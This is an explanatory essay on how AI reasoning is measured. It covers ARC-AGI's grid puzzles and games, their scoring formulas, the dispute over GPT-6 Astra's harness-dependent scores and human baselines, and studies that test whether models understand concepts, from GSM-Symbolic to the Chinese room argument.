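Priors are what the system knew at the start, and generalization is harder the more a task differs from the system's experience. A system that solves an unfamiliar puzzle after three examples therefore rates far higher than one that needs a million. Chollet defined these quantities by the length of the shortest computer programs, which nobody can calculate for a large language model. His puzzles are a practical substitute, designed to require few priors, allow little experience and be new to whoever takes the test.

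### A grid puzzle

The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people have from early childhood. For the newest version, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists objects that persist and collide, simple geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, basic physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The designers ruled out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go".

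A puzzle might have three worked examples, each a pair of coloured grids. The first input grid shows two blue rectangles in outline on a black background. In the output grid, the larger rectangle has turned yellow inside and the smaller one hasn't changed. A solver might guess that yellow goes in the larger shape, but in the second example the smaller one turns yellow. The solver then notices that every rectangle that stayed black inside has a gap in its outline. The third example fits this rule. The test grid has two crooked loops instead of rectangles, one closed and one open. The solver has to fill the closed loop with yellow and get every cell of the output right.

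Solving this takes an idea of inside and outside but no vocabulary or schooling. A program can't look up the answer if no other puzzle uses the rule, and three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. People take about 30 seconds on average over an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds over one from ARC-AGI-2, which often requires several rules in sequence. (Mitchell and colleagues built a related set, ConceptARC, to check whether a solver has understood the concept behind a puzzle.)

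### How systems solved the first two versions

| Year | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner, searching through hand-written operations | About 20% | – |
| 2024 | Competition entry using test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, with heavy computing | 87.5% | – |
| 2025 | o3 as released | – | Under 3% |
| 2025 | Competition winner, NVIDIA's NVARC team | – | 24% |
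| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% |

The early winners wrote programs that tried many combinations of simple operations on a grid until one reproduced all the examples. Larger language models made little difference, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI approaches scored below 20% until 2024. That year's advance came from test-time training, in which a system keeps adjusting its network on a puzzle's examples before it answers.

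Then OpenAI previewed o3, which reasons at length before replying. It scored 75.7% within a $10,000 budget and 87.5% with much more computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this a genuine breakthrough and said that o3 was arguably approaching human-level performance on puzzles of this kind. Fortune (2024) quoted Chollet as saying that the new capabilities demanded "serious scientific attention". A few months later ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles of the same general type, and reported that the commercial version of o3 scored under 3% on it. By September 2026, OpenAI listed its own GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and Astra at 89% or more on ARC-AGI-2.

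In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize credits the puzzles with detecting when AI systems became able to reason about something new, but it also believes that the best models have overfitted to the puzzles. This can happen even if a developer never sees the private puzzles. The developer can have a model invent and solve similar ones, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, hardly any puzzle of that type is unfamiliar. The model's high score then comes from experience, which Chollet's ratio counts against it.

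The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning used green for 3 and magenta for 6, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, many of which are public. It isn't known how much of the model's score depended on that training.

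Very small networks can also do well. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, trained a network with seven million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) that solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles. Large language models typically have many billions of parameters. Her network could do nothing except such puzzles, so a good score on ARC-AGI-1 can't be enough to show general intelligence. This result is consistent with Chollet's definition, which requires efficient learning over a wide range of tasks, because the network learned only one narrow family. But the result weakens the case for treating a large model's score as a sign of general ability, especially if its developer may also have trained it specifically for these puzzles.

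### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Suppose a game opens with a blue square, a yellow ring and a white bar. The player presses a key and the square moves left, so the keys probably steer it. The square stops when it hits the bar. It turns yellow when it passes over the ring, and when it reaches the bar again, the bar disappears and the level ends. The player now has a theory about colours and bars, which the next level will complicate. Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from earlier ones.

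The designers required each game to be new. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also tested the levels with players that chose actions at random, and rejected any level that such a player would win more than once in 10,000 tries, except the easy opening level.

Of the 135 games, the public can play 25, which have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. ARC Prize also wrote a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that scores on those games prove nothing. The private games use largely different rules, so training on copies of the public ones should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

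### How a game becomes a score

A system's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level on its first encounter with the game. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the system took, then:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the system takes 20, the system scores (10/20)², or 25%. At 100 actions it scores 1%. A level it doesn't finish scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number.

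Suppose a game has six levels. A system matches the baseline on levels 1, 3 and 5, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 4, and never finishes level 6. Its score is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 21 = 50%

A further rule caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels finished, here 15/21, or 71%, so a system can't make up for an unfinished level by finishing the others very quickly.

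The designers squared the ratio to penalize systems that try moves blindly until something works. Both leading entries in a 2025 trial competition had relied on this kind of search. The winner, a small image-processing network that predicted which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58%. The forum commenter momom2 complains in *momom2's Shortform* that squaring punishes below-human performance for no good reason and makes the score informative only near human level.

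The complaint is fair for systems in the middle of the range. A system that finishes every level in three times the human number of actions scores 11%, while one that needs one and a half times as many scores 44%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden leap. But squaring can't explain the tiny scores at launch, which came mostly from models failing to finish levels. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so it scores at least 4% on any level it finishes. A model could get 0.5% overall by finishing only the first level in one game out of ten, in the human number of actions.

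The cut-off may lower a system's score by more than ARC Prize suggests, because a system stopped on level 2 cannot play the later levels, which count for most of the score. The foundation calls the effect negligible because a slow finish earns so little.

### What ARC Prize changed after the launch

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten human players and no level could score more than 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score to 115%. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an unlucky early choice in some levels could put the best possible result out of reach, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. ARC Prize raised the cap because a single poor level had pulled down the overall scores of people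 who beat the baseline on most levels.

The change made little difference to the scores at the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.37% to 0.40%, which moved Opus from third place to first.

ARC Prize says that a system with a score of 100% has matched the median human's efficiency on every level. This doesn't follow when the cap on level scores is above 100%, because high scores on some levels can offset low scores on others. The paper is inconsistent about the cap. Its text gives the highest level score as 115%, but its printed formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%. If a system beat the baseline by 15% on the first five levels of a six-level game and took twice as many actions as the human baseline on the last, it would score 100% by the printed formula but 89% by the text.

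### From under 1% to 99.9%

No model reached 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, each obtained with a different harness.

With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, the developer's own software preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the 55 semi-private games, at different settings for how much the model reasons:

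| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Approximate cost | Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised Astra's score and lowered the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none". ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so a difference of about a point between settings may be due to chance.

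Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It presumably did this with the adapter, because the same performance with the Standard harness would have scored far above 62.7%. ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play.

Astra was much less efficient with money. The best adapter run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid human testers around $130 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $14 a game, plus $5 for each one they solved. Cost doesn't affect the score because ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, not internal computation, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. ARC Prize reports cost separately. Its testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, which every run in the table exceeded.

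OpenAI changed some of the results it reported around the launch. Its draft for journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, while its published table gives 99.9%. ARC Prize had measured both scores, at different effort settings, so OpenAI probably just switched to the higher one. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI also changed five other metrics after the post went online, including Astra's reported hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2%. TNW says that the figure later went back to 4.2%.

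### Which of Astra's scores counts

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it intended to report official scores without any harness. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers around it, and it had evidence that the two were easy to confuse. A team at Duke University had built a harness using three of the public games. On a variant of one public game outside those three, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another, it scored 0% either way.

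In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed older material instead of deleting it (compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

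ARC Prize's evidence from the Duke harness is a weak argument against these settings. The Duke researchers designed their software around particular games, whereas OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products and says they do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had itself predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would be built into commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning was.

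The argument for preserving Astra's reasoning also resembles Burnell and colleagues' argument for testing whole systems, including their built-in tools. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for people and machines, but the people who took the test did not have to forget their reasoning after every move.

Defenders of the Standard harness can reply that it gives every developer's model the same interface. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played without the adapter. Astra scored 62.7% without it. Outsiders can also read a model's notes, but they can't check what it kept in its stored reasoning. Deciding what to write down is also a useful ability, and Astra was much better at it than earlier models, though far from perfect.

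ARC Prize now says that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and may report both. *Gubernaut* (2026) similarly argues that testing a full AI system measures how capable it is, while testing it with and without a component measures what the component adds. Better memory between moves added 37 points to Astra's best score.

The Standard score is fairer for comparing models until every developer's model has an adapter. But ARC Prize defines AGI as a *system* that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, the right thing to judge seems to be a system that customers can use, with general-purpose memory and no special preparation for the games. The adapter score is therefore more relevant to AGI, provided that OpenAI had not prepared the model itself with large numbers of similar games. Comparing the two scores can't show whether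 it had, because both come from the same model.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this means only that at least two people solved each one. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize has not reported that anyone finished them all.

The 100% figure for humans is partly a result of how the games were selected. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and sent a game back to its developers if fewer than two people solved it. If only one person in five can solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten people will solve it is about 62%, so a game that most people fail can easily qualify as solvable by humans.

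The results for individual players are much lower. ARC Prize lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI used the game logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48% under the official rules. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the completion rate makes its estimate plausible, and momom2 had estimated a range of roughly 40–80% from ARC Prize's charts.

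The 48% figure comes from members of the public, who might have done better under other conditions. They had one attempt at each game, and the testers asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. They were also free to give up, and each win added only $5 to a fixed fee, so they had little reason to persist with a hard game. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes. With a few hours, most of these people could probably have solved more games.

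ARC Prize's baseline for each level is the median among the people who finished it. Because it excludes those who got stuck, the baseline is well above the average tester's performance. A system that scores 100% does about as well as a hypothetical person who never gets stuck.

If the average person scores about 48%, Astra may have done better even with the Standard harness. But the human estimate comes from the public games and Astra's score from the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* says the private games are significantly harder for both humans and AI, but ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the paper. If the paper is right, the average person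 would score less than 48% on the games Astra played, and Astra's lead would be larger.

### Why a full score isn't proof of AGI

After Astra's results, ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's definition requires a system to be able to learn any skill that a human can, and the games cover a small part of that range. Each game takes a few minutes, offers a handful of possible actions and signals clearly when a level is complete. Learning to manage a team or care for a patient takes months, and the learner may never find out which decisions were right.

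That clear signal matters because ARC Prize thinks current models reason well mainly where they have relevant knowledge and a computer can check their answers. A game meets the second condition. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model to win them, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the grid puzzles. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra, but the score alone can't rule it out.

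Still, ARC Prize had raised expectations. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI. The best Standard score then rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months, which is real progress by his account, and ARC Prize called the results state-of-the-art. Its paper had also warned that the gap between AI and humans was a moving target that would require new tests. This position is consistent, but it means that a high score can't establish AGI, even though a low score can count against it.

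The way ARC Prize chooses its tasks has a similar effect. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Models will start with a low score on any test built to that rule, however capable they are at other things. Chollet has suggested that the series would naturally end when nobody can find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. One saturated benchmark doesn't show that this point has arrived, since the designers may not have found the next weakness yet. ARC Prize plans to release a new version roughly once a year, but as of late November 2026 its testing policy named no successor to ARC-AGI-3.

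## Tests of understanding

A system can get a high score on ARC-AGI's puzzles without using the ideas the designers had in mind, such as inside and outside. Tests of understanding are designed to detect this, often by changing a question so that a shortcut would fail. Researchers have reported many failures on these tests, but newer models have overcome some of them, and a failure doesn't always show a lack of understanding.

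### Changing the question but not the problem

An early test of this kind used sentences such as "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big." The reader has to say what was too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. Researchers call such pairs Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In 2011 another computer scientist, Hector Levesque, proposed them as an alternative to the Turing test because he expected a machine would need common sense to answer them. By 2019, language models were answering about 90% of a standard set correctly. Many researchers suspected that the models had found some of the answers through word associations alone.

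Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers but not the reasoning required. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into the models' training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

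Accuracy fell most when a problem included a clause that made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%, and first showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem often didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

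Later analyses weakened the evidence from changing the names and numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect for only eight. Some of that effect came from larger numbers in the new problems, which made the arithmetic harder. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* notes that nearly all the open-weight models in the original study were small.

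In a 2026 rerun of the test with irrelevant clauses, the drop in accuracy depended on which clauses counted as irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the results for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with added clauses, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, and accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and rejected 88% of the problems because the added clause might be relevant or ambiguous. On the remaining 117 problems, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which could be chance. A more lenient check by Opus kept 36% of the problems, and the drop was again too small to distinguish from zero.

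According to the post, the models had made a reasonable guess, because a person who mentions small fruit probably thinks it matters. This is fair for some of the clauses, such as one stating that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which would change his total. But the check also removed a clause about how much the same bags had held last season, which a careful reader would ignore. An AI model chose the clauses, so it kept those that a model could already recognise as irrelevant, and it isn't surprising that other models ignored them too. The rerun shows that 2026 models handle clearly irrelevant information well, but not that the original failures were all sensible readings.

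Strange formatting still causes trouble for some models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Opus 4.6. All the models remained fairly accurate when the researchers substituted different words, the change most like the one in GSM-Symbolic. Opus's large drop is therefore probably better evidence of trouble with oddly presented text than of a weak grasp of mathematics.

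### Asking for a definition, then for its use

Teachers ask for definitions in exams because people who can define a concept can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether this also holds for models. They say a model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it correctly answers questions that would prove understanding in a person but still gets the concept wrong.

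They define this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and the correct interpretation is *f\**. People misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions *S*, which the researchers call a keystone, such that:

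if a person's *f* agrees with *f\** on every question in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

A model's understanding of a concept is called potemkin if the model answers every question on a test of the concept correctly but misinterprets the concept in other cases. Passing the test then doesn't show that the model understands the concept, even though it would show that a person does.

Mancoridis and colleagues first tested understanding by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then measured how often a model made mistakes with a concept it had defined correctly.

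| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported rate for the first task is double the error rate, so that a model guessing at random would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

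*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, also on LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap, because the study's argument depends on people not making such mistakes. The post also halves the error rates for all three tasks, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the first, so the post's figures for writing and editing are too low.

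The formal definition is also very strict, because a single wrong answer makes *f* differ from *f\**. A poet who defines a haiku correctly but miscounts the syllables once would have potemkin understanding, unless the examiner excuses the slip.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models whether their own examples fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. This result is harder to dismiss for lack of a human baseline, because a model that writes an example of a slant rhyme and then classifies it as something else has made at least one mistake.

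*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found similar gaps by testing whether models would reject false definitions. Researchers made these by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out that a standby component takes over when the *primary* component fails. All the models accepted 69 of the false definitions. In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected, so thinking for longer doesn't always help.

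*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can use what they have worked out about other people's minds. For example, an examiner might ask whether a shopper knows that a sealed carton of milk has gone sour, and then whether she will pay for it. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states but only 27.5% of those about behaviour and judgment. The gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across models on SimpleToM but was below nine points on another benchmark, so its size depends heavily on the questions.

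### Asking for the rule behind an answer

An examiner can also ask a system how it got its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle focuses on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had earlier reported that people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%.

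Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to provide the output grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether the rule captured the intended concept, fitted the worked examples in some unintended way, or was wrong. They compared the models with people who had done the same puzzles for an earlier study.

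In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the worked examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude took the numbers for the least common colours and chose the second smallest, which happened to be right, so an ordinary benchmark would have given it full credit.

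| Solver | Form of the puzzles | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Numbers | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Numbers | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Numbers | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | Pictures | 73% | About 7% |

The human score is lower than in 2023, presumably because Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts. By that measure, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but it relied on unintended rules much more often than they did.

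The comparison of rules is weaker than the table suggests. For about 19% of the grids that people got right, their rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those grids had come from unintended rules, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true difference could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the colour codes. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts with numbers. They reply that others had treated high scores on numerical puzzles as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails whether or not people would take those shortcuts.

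When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, their scores fell sharply. Even with image-analysis tools, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right, though it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. So the scores understated the models' grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were pictures, even though they had overstated it when the puzzles were numbers.

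Models in 2026 still have trouble applying such rules consistently. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. A solver that has found the real rule should get all ten right, while one that relies on a coincidental pattern will probably fail on some. The highest-scoring model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

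This criterion penalizes occasional slips heavily. A person who understood every rule but made a mistake on 5% of grids would get all ten right on only about 60% of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right would complete only about 1% of the puzzles. The best model completed far more than that, which suggests that it had reliably learned some of the rules. Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do.

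### Making a puzzle bigger until the model fails

A person who understands how to solve a problem should need more patience, but no new ideas, to solve a bigger version of it. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

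In "The Illusion of Thinking", Apple researchers compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with their standard counterparts (DeepSeek's R1 with V3, for example). The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The researchers saw this failure as a fundamental limitation that reasoning had only postponed.

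But the larger puzzles also require much longer answers. A tower of *N* disks needs 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Suppose a model uses the correct method but has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each move, and any error ruins the solution. It will solve about 36% of ten-disk puzzles and practically no fifteen-disk ones, even though it uses the same method for both.

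*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the related objection that the experiment did not distinguish limits on how much a model can write from limits on its reasoning. It adds that some of the puzzles were impossible, so a model could score zero for failing to find a solution that didn't exist. The comment's human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. This is an unusual conflict of interest, but anybody can check whether a puzzle has a solution. The comment recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves, which would test whether a model knows the method without requiring it to write out every move.

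The leading 2026 models seem to have no published scores on these puzzles. They would very likely do better if they could run code, since a few lines can solve a tower of any size and the models complete much harder programming jobs in METR's tests. Without code, they would still fail on a tall enough tower, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that could write a thousand times as much would manage only about ten more disks.

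### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. A tired accountant may add up a column wrongly despite knowing how to add, and a pupil who can't add may copy the right answer. To conclude from a model's failure that it lacks understanding, researchers therefore need some evidence that the failure didn't have another cause, as the accountant's did.

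Researchers can get this evidence by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the ability appears. When o3 got ConceptARC puzzles as numbers instead of pictures, its score more than doubled, so its trouble with the pictures was mostly in reading and drawing grids. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) similarly claims that earlier models already had most of the skills needed to answer questions about what other people believe, but that odd prompts disrupted their reasoning, and that reasoning models are more robust. On SimpleToM, researchers closed part of the gap between recognising a mental state and applying that knowledge, although they warn that the comparison alone can't show that the knowledge was already in the model.

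A defender of the models can misuse this argument by blaming every failure on performance rather than a lack of competence. That claim is testable only if the defender says in advance which change would restore the ability. Hidden competence may also be of little practical use. For example, an employer who needs correct accounts could not rely on a system that knows tax law but misapplies it whenever a client phrases something oddly.

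Another reply is that people fail such variations too. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect a change of names to confuse a schoolchild with real mathematical understanding, but their study included no schoolchildren. Studies that did test people give this reply mixed support. Beger and colleagues cite studies of letter puzzles, such as working out what happens to "ijk" if "abc" becomes "abd", in which some variations affected the performance of GPT-3 and GPT-4 but not that of people. Those models are old, but the design is better than one without people because it shows that the variations themselves were not especially hard.

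Tests that ask for a rule also assume that the model used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues found that the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This gives the assumption some support, but a model could produce a grid by one method and then describe a different rule that fits it. In the software-engineering study, models sometimes identified a flaw in a definition while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway, so their written reasoning did not always determine their answers. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often give plausible explanations of their own behaviour without knowing its real causes.

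A model may also use a good rule on one attempt at a puzzle and a shortcut on another. Beger and colleagues ran the models three times on the same puzzles and put the rules the models stated in the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. Reporting how often a model uses the intended concept would be more accurate than saying whether the model understands it.

### Looking inside the models

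Researchers can examine a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while working on a problem, instead of relying on its explanation. Mondorf and colleagues did this to see which of their 1,600 puzzles the models represented similarly. The puzzles fell into clear groups based on what the solver had to do to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them. These groups mostly did not match concepts such as "inside and outside". Two puzzles about moving objects often had similar representations even if they involved different concepts and had quite different rules.

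This is evidence that models don't memorise each puzzle separately, because they represent something that many puzzles share. It is weaker evidence that they lack the intended concepts. A model could group puzzles by action and still use the concept "inside" correctly when choosing which object to recolour. Finding a pattern inside a model also doesn't prove that the model uses it to reach the answer. To show that, researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the answer changed as expected.

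Internal evidence could also help explain failures such as the kiwi mistake. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out that most critics of models' arithmetic have shown only that extra clauses cause errors, without finding which parts of the model are responsible. A model that calculated the right total and then misinterpreted the extra clause would need a different repair from one that never represented the problem properly.

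### Whether behaviour can ever be enough

Some philosophers think that no behavioural test can establish understanding. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man uses the rulebook to pass out symbols that are excellent answers. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following a program, as the man does, can't be sufficient for understanding. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite this argument when they distinguish real comprehension from pattern matching.

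In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any Turing test of that length just by looking up each reply. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by how it responds to inputs, interacts with other states and affects behaviour. They commonly answer Searle that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, much as a person can understand English although no single brain cell does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Functionalists can answer that he would then be running a second system that understands Chinese, even though he could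 not tell. Many people find this hard to believe, and the dispute remains unresolved.

Functionalists can accept Block's example, because they don't think behaviour alone is enough either. A lookup table has no internal states that combine and interact the way beliefs do. They can add that nobody could build such a table. If the judge could send any of a million sensible messages at each turn, a conversation with only 14 of them could go 10⁸⁴ different ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that answers well across that range must be working out its replies somehow, so its behaviour can be good evidence of what is inside it, though not proof.

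A machine that works out its answers may still do so badly, using a large collection of shortcuts that happen to cover the usual questions. Tests of understanding can help detect this because the shortcuts should fail on some well-chosen variation of those questions. The tests can't answer Searle, who would say that even a machine that passed every variation was only manipulating symbols. Evidence of orderly internal representations wouldn't persuade him either, since he would regard those as more symbols.

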